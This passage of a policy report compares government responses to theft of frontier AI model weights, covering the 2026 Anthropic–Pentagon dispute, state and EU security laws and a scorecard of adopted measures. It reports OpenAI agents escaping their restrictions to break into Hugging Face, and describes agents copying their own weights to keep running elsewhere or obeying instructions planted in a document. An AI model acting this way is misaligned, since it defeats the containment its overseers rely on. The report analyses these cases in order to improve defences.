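A lab can also change its policy. Updates are often sensible, since a security plan from 2023 would miss much of what labs have since learned. But suppose a lab has promised to reach SL4 before it trains a model with certain abilities, and it is running a year late. It can break its promise by training the model anyway, or it can first rewrite the policy to require only SL3. An outsider who compares the lab's behaviour only with its current policy would count the second choice as compliance. This makes it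 hard to say how often labs have missed their commitments, and it is a good reason to have someone other than the lab maintain the standard.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint listed other steps that frontier developers had already taken voluntarily: adopting commitments to the White House, letting CAISI evaluate models before release, signing the EU's code of practice and working with the UK's AI Security Institute. This cooperation is substantial, but officials mostly learn from pre-release testing what a model can do. If they find that it can plan a cyberattack, they know why a spy would want it but not whether he could get it.

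Voluntary government help also has weaknesses. People interviewed for the RAND study said that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies was confusing. One wanted fewer technical details that companies can get elsewhere and more assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. The study also cites a 2019 survey of IT staff whose organisations used threat intelligence, in which fewer than one in five named a government programme as their main source.

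Government hackers may be more useful than commercial ones for testing labs' security. Commercial break-in tests typically last two or three months, whereas CISA spent eight months on one test of a federal agency, which is closer to how a patient foreign intelligence service would attack. Labs could invite government tests under any of the four options, but only the law in RAND's sketch would require some labs to accept them.

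### What the Hugging Face attack showed

OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, including avoiding embarrassment and questions from senators. So a lab with money, expertise and a clear interest in controlling its systems can still fail to do so.

This weakens the argument that labs will protect themselves because they have so much to lose, but it doesn't prove that a law would have prevented the attack. Legal duties work best when a company knows what to do but would rather not pay for it, and they help much less when it wrongly believes its controls are adequate. An independent tester might have found the problem first. A law could require such a test, but a lab could also arrange one voluntarily.

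Containing a model and keeping out spies are related problems, and some measures, such as isolated networks, help with both. An agent that has escaped its restrictions might also steal weights, or help a spy steal them. But the two problems need different defences. Vetting staff can identify people whom a spy could bribe, blackmail or seduce, but it does little to contain a model. And a spy may persuade an employee to explain a training method, which containing the model would not prevent.

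Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would delay a thief with a terabyte of weights for days. But an agent attacking another company might need to send only a few megabytes of commands and code, which would take seconds. A lab could therefore have excellent protection against weight theft and very poor containment, or the reverse, so a law written in response to the attack should cover both problems explicitly.

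### Can government do the job?

Opponents of mandates worry, with good reason, that officials aren't competent enough to secure labs. Spies have stolen millions of the government's security clearance files. In an eight-month test, CISA hackers imitating a foreign state compromised an agency's network and found possible routes to other systems. But the test also showed that the government employs people who can find such weaknesses. Under RAND's sketch, people like them would test the labs, and the compromised agency would have no advisory role.

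Government approval can also take too long. FedRAMP, which one of RAND's schemes would extend to AI, has had trouble keeping up with applications, and some federal agencies have responded by using cloud services it hasn't approved. If the same thing happened with AI, officials would be using unapproved models despite the rules.

A regulator would also collect information that spies want. In RAND's sketch, leading labs would send the new institute their security plans, the results of regular vulnerability scans and quarterly reports on lesser incidents. A thief who broke into the institute could learn the weak points of all of these labs at once. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive documents at the labs, but the institute would still need security at least as good as theirs. Mandates may therefore make labs safer only if the regulator is also very hard to hack.

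The opponents also worry about trust. The best test so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although it had nothing to do with theft. Anthropic wanted to prevent the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with it. The law he used had historically been reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

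A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Washington Post reported that the military was still using Claude at the time to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and blocked the designation permanently. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, one of her reasons was that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology days before he called it a threat, which implies that he thought the technology essential.

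The ruling also bears on whether the government is competent to regulate lab security. Officials had claimed that Anthropic could keep secret access to Claude after the military installed it, and Lin found that it couldn't. Mondaq quotes her conclusion that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. A security regulator that made a similar mistake could force labs to spend heavily on the wrong defences.

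The Pentagon had also used a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in its favour, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude so that it refused legitimate military work. The judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions but held that this law didn't require bad motives on Anthropic's part. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it on defence work, but the rest of the federal government can still buy it.

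The case was still open in November. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

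The dispute should worry supporters of mandates. One court found that officials had used a security law to punish a company for its opinions, and another allowed much the same result under a law that defines risk more broadly. A mandate that required only "adequate" security, and let officials decide what that meant, would give them similar opportunities to punish companies.

Officials could also abuse RAND's federal approval scheme, which depends on the government's power to withdraw approval. Mitch and colleagues rated the scheme a medium burden because labs could decline to take part. But a lab could join voluntarily and then find that leaving, or offending an official, harmed it far more than it had expected. Losing every company that supplies the Pentagon, for example, is much worse than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The team compared its schemes on coverage, security, burden and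 industry involvement, but not on how easily officials could abuse them.

Their version of a mandate would nevertheless have treated Anthropic better than the Pentagon did. Anthropic got no notice and no chance to reply before the government publicly barred it from federal work. Under the mandate, a lab that failed an inspection would get a list of problems to fix before it faced a fine, typically within 90 days for moderate problems and 30 days for critical ones. A five-member, Senate-confirmed board would oversee major enforcement decisions. Officials might still abuse a mandate, but they would have to invent a security failure and defend it. The courts offer some protection too, although Anthropic waited six months for its final ruling in California.

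### Evidence, values and interests

Better evidence would settle only part of this dispute. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, suggest comparing governance proposals by the assumptions behind them, so that officials can act without committing too early. This works well for lab security because people who want different policies often agree about the facts. Aschenbrenner and Andreessen, for example, agree about how easily labs leak.

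Similarly, Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that Claude was useful for war but disagreed about who should decide how to use it, so more data on break-ins wouldn't have settled the dispute. Values can also lead people to read the same fact in opposite ways. Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI could be a reason to trust a company that limits how its model is used, but a think tank aligned with Trump cited them in support of the Pentagon, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

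Disputes about evidence are easier to make progress on. For example, break-in tests could show whether inspections improve security. IAPS's *After Mythos* calls on the government to secure model weights against adversaries and to build its own capacity. People who doubt officials' competence could support the second request even if they oppose the first.

A party's interests don't make its argument wrong, but they are a reason to be more careful with it. When a lab that already meets a standard says everyone should have to meet it, or an investor in start-ups says rules would crush start-ups, it makes sense to check whether anyone with less at stake agrees. In the table, the first two columns after the names mainly cover evidence, the next covers values and the last covers interests.

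| Who | Evidence: how serious is theft? | Evidence: will labs do enough themselves? | Values: who should decide? | Interests: what is at stake for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | It could decide who leads in AI | No company can resist an all-out Chinese effort | The elected government | Runs a fund that bets on AGI |
| Gladstone AI | China has almost certainly entered every frontier lab | No, labs have left serious flaws open | Companies do the research under government supervision | Wrote its 2024 plan under a State Department contract |
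| Mitch and colleagues, RAND | Depends on how dangerous models become | Market pressure may not be enough against states | Policymakers, according to the risk they see | Gifts paid for the study, some from a funder of the SL5 Task Force |
| Nevo, Institute for Progress | A stolen model could matter greatly to national security | Not at SL5, because competitors can skip the cost | Government builds the tools now and can consider compulsion later | Led the RAND study that defined SL5 |
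| Anthropic | Losing one model could badly damage export controls | They need intelligence, standards and incentives | Labs can refuse some military uses | Sells closed models and already follows much of its own advice |
| OpenAI | Serious enough to ask for classified intelligence | They need federal help, and since 2026 some binding safety rules | The federal government rather than the states | Sells closed models and wants protection from state rules |
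| Meta | Focuses on losing the race in open models instead | Openness finds flaws that secrecy hides | Developers, who should be free to publish | Gave its best-known models away |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Labs leak, and keeping secrets was never realistic | Andreessen compares their security to Swiss cheese | Markets, with laws against harmful use | Invests in start-ups, and Andreessen is on the board of a security firm |
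| Trump administration | Theft helps China catch up | Mostly, with official help | Officials, mostly without standing rules | Wants fast growth and free military use of models |

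## Which recommendations governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments acted on some of these proposals while the disputes behind them were still unresolved. By the end of November 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws that touch on how labs protect their models. The US federal government had mostly issued advice and told its agencies to produce more.

The scorecard below gives each of fifteen recommendations one of five grades:

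- Binding law: a statute or regulation obliges developers to do something, even if its start date is still to come.
- In force: labs can already use the policy, programme or guidance.
- Announced: a government has promised it or ordered an agency to produce it, but labs can't use it yet.
- Withdrawn: a government adopted it and then cancelled it.
- Not adopted: the government that would have to act hasn't done so.

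| Recommendation | Who asked for something like it | Instrument and date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threat intelligence with labs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Joint advisory, September 2026 | In force, for distillation |
| Help labs clear and vet people | Anthropic, OpenAI, Nevo | Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Announced |
| Write standards for secure AI data centres | Anthropic | NIST draft, July 2026 | Announced |
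| Publish NSA guidance against theft by states | The Cipher Brief, Covino of IAPS | Section 6601 of the defence act, December 2025 | Announced |
| Put security terms in government contracts | Anthropic | Section 1513 of the same act | Announced |
| Test labs' systems by agreement | OpenAI, Google | CAISI and UK agreements, 2025 and 2026 | In force |
| Fund a national effort to reach SL5 | Nevo | None | Not adopted |
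| Oblige labs by federal law to secure their models | Amodei in 2023, Alstott | FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026 | Not adopted |
| Make developers report their security to government | Alstott, for computing clusters | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Withdrawn, January 2025 |
| Control exports of weights | Anthropic | Commerce Department rule, January 2025 | Withdrawn, never enforced |
| Make labs publish security plans and accept audits | Supporters of SB 1047 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 and 2026 | Binding law |
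| Require adequate security of developers | Amodei and Alstott, for the US | EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Binding law |
| Start a government-run project | Aschenbrenner, the US-China commission | None | Not adopted |
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, IBM | Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Not adopted by Congress |
| Leave open weights unrestricted | Meta, IBM | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | In force |

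The grades are based on what labs have received or are required to do. The rows on NSA guidance and Pentagon contracts would have higher grades if passing a statute were enough, but those statutes impose requirements on agencies, not labs.

### Warnings, vetting and testing

The advisory of 8 September 2026 is the most detailed official public warning that labs have received. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies traced the copying back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised labs to look for accounts with far more usage than their subscriptions would suggest, to alter answers to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful as training data, and to share their findings with cloud companies and other labs.

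None of this would help a lab notice that a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of its engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also asked for classified information, which agencies may be giving them privately, so the grade could be too low.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set up a voluntary process for companies and agencies to exchange technical details of attacks, expired on 30 January 2026. In April, when the Congressional Research Service published *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Congress was still considering whether to renew it. Companies can share information without the Act, but it had protected them from some lawsuits for doing so.

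President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it US policy to protect American ideas from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Most of its instructions to agencies concern other things, but it tells them to form a clearinghouse within 30 days where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The clearinghouse could shrink the backlog of unfixed flaws that Lohn described. It could also gather information about many companies' unfixed flaws in one place, which would make it an attractive target for theft.

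The June memorandum lists help with vetting among the things agencies could offer, but the proposal has gone no further. A lab would still need to know who runs the checks, how long they take and what happens to a researcher who fails one. NIST's data centre standard is further along, but it is still a first draft, so labs can't yet show customers that they comply with it.

Testing has progressed more. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* announced that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had found security problems in both companies' AI systems, and that the companies had made improvements as a result. NIST presented this work as carrying out the AI Action Plan's instruction to protect the private sector from hackers. The announcement describes tests of AI systems but doesn't mention any attempt to reach the weights.

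The UK also relies on cooperation. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which covers protecting models and the infrastructure they run on. It hasn't passed a law requiring frontier developers to secure their model weights.

### What Congress asked of the NSA

Most federal AI legislation passed since late 2022 has been part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), as Kraus (2026) explains in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act for the 2026 fiscal year became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states.

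The idea had been more ambitious in June 2025, when members of Congress introduced it as the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025).

| | The bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A progress report after 90 days and a final one after 270 | None |
| Attackers | Hostile states and other well-resourced groups | Hostile states |
| What to protect | Models, weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights" | AI technologies, not defined further |
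| Work with labs | Interviews, expert panels and visits to facilities | Voluntary collaboration, if the NSA's director wants it |
| Role of government | Identify which levels of security need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical government-run project | Nothing |
| Publication | A public version | Classified or unclassified |

Section 6601 adds sabotage and the supply chain, which matter if an attacker would rather damage a model than copy it. But the study proposed in the bill would have answered the question that divides the camps, which is how much security a lab can achieve without the state. Congress could have commissioned the study without committing itself, since the bill ruled out using it to justify regulation.

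Under the bill's timetable, counted from December, the NSA would have owed Congress a final report by 14 September 2026, but Section 6601 sets no deadline. The agency does not appear to have published any guidance under the section, though it could have circulated some in classified form. Its AI Security Center has issued other advice, including guidance in May on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI systems to other software (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*).

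The September advisory arguably fulfils part of the original idea. The bill's definition of technology theft included the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover a Chinese company that distils a model through customer accounts. Section 6601 doesn't define theft, so the NSA can decide whether distillation counts.

### Security terms for Pentagon suppliers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes closest to Anthropic's 2023 proposal on purchasing. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command.

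Under Section 1513, contractors would have to protect source code, weights, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". This covers algorithmic insights, which SB 1047 left out, but only for AI that the Pentagon acquires. A lab that sold the Pentagon an older model would have to protect that model and the methods behind it, but not necessarily a better one it was testing internally.

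In *CMMC For AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the terms to influence the wider market because the Pentagon buys so much, and thinks they may help set de facto industry standards. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023. But Anthropic may not be a supplier after its dispute with the Pentagon, and if so, the rule closest to its own proposal wouldn't apply to it.

The terms could also turn out to be mild. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Kraus notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as the bigger danger and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board". But he thinks the Pentagon and Congress agree on cybersecurity, so the strategy doesn't necessarily mean that officials will ignore the requirement.

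Congress set no deadline for the framework, asking only for a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon the same 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its own AI systems and until 31 August to report on how well its current practices work. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and neither provision requires anyone to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon met its deadlines. Contractors don't have to do anything until the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules.

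The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 wasn't finished either. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, eight days after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate armed services committee's version.

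The House bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That could reveal thefts from the military's own systems, but it wouldn't cover a private lab's other models. The Senate committee's bill would create a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks and a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. More agents on military networks would make Section 1513 more important, since attackers could tamper with each one.

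Congress seems impatient with the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes provisions in the Senate bill that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. They are part of a wider effort to make the Pentagon carry out purchasing reforms that Congress has already passed. Threatening similar restrictions might produce the AI security framework faster than requesting another update.

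### Two measures that Washington withdrew

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force for fifteen months from October 2023, required companies developing the largest models to tell the US government who held the model weights and what physical and cyber security protected them. The companies also had to report safety test results, and anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

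The order didn't require good security, so a lab could have complied by reporting that hundreds of employees could copy its best model. But the reports would have shown officials which labs had the weakest security, information that Senators Grassley and Banks and Representative Khanna were still requesting by letter in 2026. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

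In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it exempted open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

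Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain weights in March 2025, while the rule was still in place, so it was partly asking the new administration to keep existing restrictions. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model. Each time a developer published a better open model, the closed models below that level would have dropped out of the controls. An administration that encourages companies to publish leading models would have steadily reduced what the rule covered.

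### State laws and the European duty

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and used it quietly, the lab wouldn't have to tell California. Anthropic's June 2026 framework treats the theft itself as an incident, which makes more sense, since the harm might come months later and never be traced to the stolen model.

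Legislators rewrote New York's RAISE Act to follow California's approach, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois went further with SB 315, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly report on Washington. Audits make it harder for a lab to neglect its plan, but they help with a weak plan only if the auditor can also judge the plan's quality.

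The EU has the strongest legal requirement. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text lists model theft among the dangers that companies should consider. Alstott had asked Congress for "adequate cybersecurity" at large computing clusters, and in both cases it is unclear what counts as adequate.

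In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it means to withstand, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That roughly matches SL3 on RAND's scale, which earlier drafts of the code mentioned by name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

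Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. This limit is higher than the 2% Mitch and colleagues suggested as a possible cap, but a lab with $10 billion in revenue would still owe at most $300 million, which is the same as the yearly cost of the security programme in the earlier examples.

The European duty has two further limits. It applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, and it is much less clear whether the duty covers an unreleased model that a lab uses only for its own research. Its standard covers criminals and insiders but not the Chinese and Russian intelligence services, which worry most of the American writers.

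### What Congress and the president didn't do

The federal mandate got as far as a discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have covered companies with the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, every six months, hire a licensed auditor with full access to its records, staff and systems. The draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

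The fines would have been much larger than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A lab that ignored a single violation for a year could have owed $365 million, more than the $300 million security programme costs. But the auditors would have checked whether the lab followed its own plan, and the draft defined catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The plan wouldn't have had to address the risk that the lab would lose its lead to China.

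The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills to avoid needing approval from as many as eight committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but no part had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. In late November, Trahan was still changing the part on state laws.

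Congress hadn't passed federal preemption of state AI laws either, though it had the most political effort behind it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

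Pressure can change state law without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year although the technology industry had asked him to veto it, and California's requirement to publish a plan for protecting weights remained in force. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, so the future of the state requirements depends on how well the final bill copies them.

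The SL5 effort is still mostly private. The US government hasn't publicly started anything like Nevo's sprint, and philanthropy funded much of the available technical work. In August 2026, RAND researchers published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which lists 262 controls against 31 of the most feasible attacks. They think a lab could implement the controls within six to twelve months. The government could use them as a basis for Section 1513, since RAND adapted them from a NIST catalogue that the Pentagon already uses. But SL3 is two levels below the SL5 that Nevo wants the country to prepare for.

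No government has publicly started a state-run project to build superintelligence. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which the White House has compared to the Manhattan Project, uses AI to speed up scientific research and doesn't take over AI development from the labs. Congress dropped the study of a hypothetical state-run project when it passed Section 6601, so officials would have little published groundwork if they decided to start one in a crisis.

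### The White House accord of September 2026

The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It is a single page, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of control:

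- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention stolen weights. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Cybersecurity is listed as an area to monitor alongside biosecurity and chemical threats, which suggests that it refers to what a model could do to others. A company could ask its auditor to examine how it guards its weights, but it could keep its promise without doing so.

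Microsoft didn't sign, although in 2023 it was the only company to which OpenAI distributed its proprietary weights. An agreement about theft would have needed to include the companies that hold copies of the weights as well as those that train the models.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could sensibly use those meetings to set a shared minimum for weight security. But the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that jointly adopted costly security rules could face similar claims, but a legal requirement to adopt them would largely remove that risk.

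On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that misbehave during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST counted this as progress on the AI Action Plan. The agencies advise labs to give agents as little access as possible and to assume the agents will find any gap in the defences.

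The new guidance mentions model weights because an agent that copies its own weights could keep running somewhere else. But the agencies excluded actions directed by an "adversarial source" from their definition of a control incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). If an agent copies a lab's weights to an outside server, the lab has a control incident if the agent decided to do so by itself, but an ordinary cybersecurity incident if a spy planted the instruction in a document the agent was reading. Labs would do well to prepare for both together, since they may not know at first which one they are dealing with.

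The president has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The director is well placed to raise espionage, but the force's task is very broad.

### The score by camp

| Camp | Binding law | In force | Announced | Withdrawn | Not adopted |
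|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership (7) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mandate (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Laissez-faire (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Government-run project (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Supporters of partnership have the most rows partly because they made the most specific requests. Anthropic's eight requests on lab security produce more rows than a demand for one strong law. Both of the mandate camp's successes came outside the federal government. A new president cancelled or abandoned the two withdrawn measures, which supports the Atlantic Council's argument that only legislation lasts. Most of the partnership camp's measures have not been cancelled or abandoned, but four of the seven haven't reached labs yet, so there is less to cancel.

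The count gives every row equal weight, though the rows differ in importance. Pentagon contract terms that require protection at the level of national security systems could improve security more than an advisory and a testing agreement combined. The count also classes contract conditions as partnership because a lab can decline the contract, although to a lab that depends on the Pentagon they would feel much like a mandate.

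A match between a proposal and a measure does not show that the proposal caused it. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, months before RAND's final report and more than a year before the American consultation. The Trump administration had its own reasons to support open models and would probably have done so without Meta's filing. The NSA, the FBI and CISA were already issuing joint warnings about Russian hackers and ransomware, so they might well have published one about distillation even if no lab had asked.

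The wording of the Readiness Act is better evidence of influence. The Act directed the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure AI models from states, which fits RAND very closely, and its reference to "levels of security" recalls RAND's scale. Its drafters had evidently read the research. Congress then left both the research centre clause and the levels out of Section 6601.
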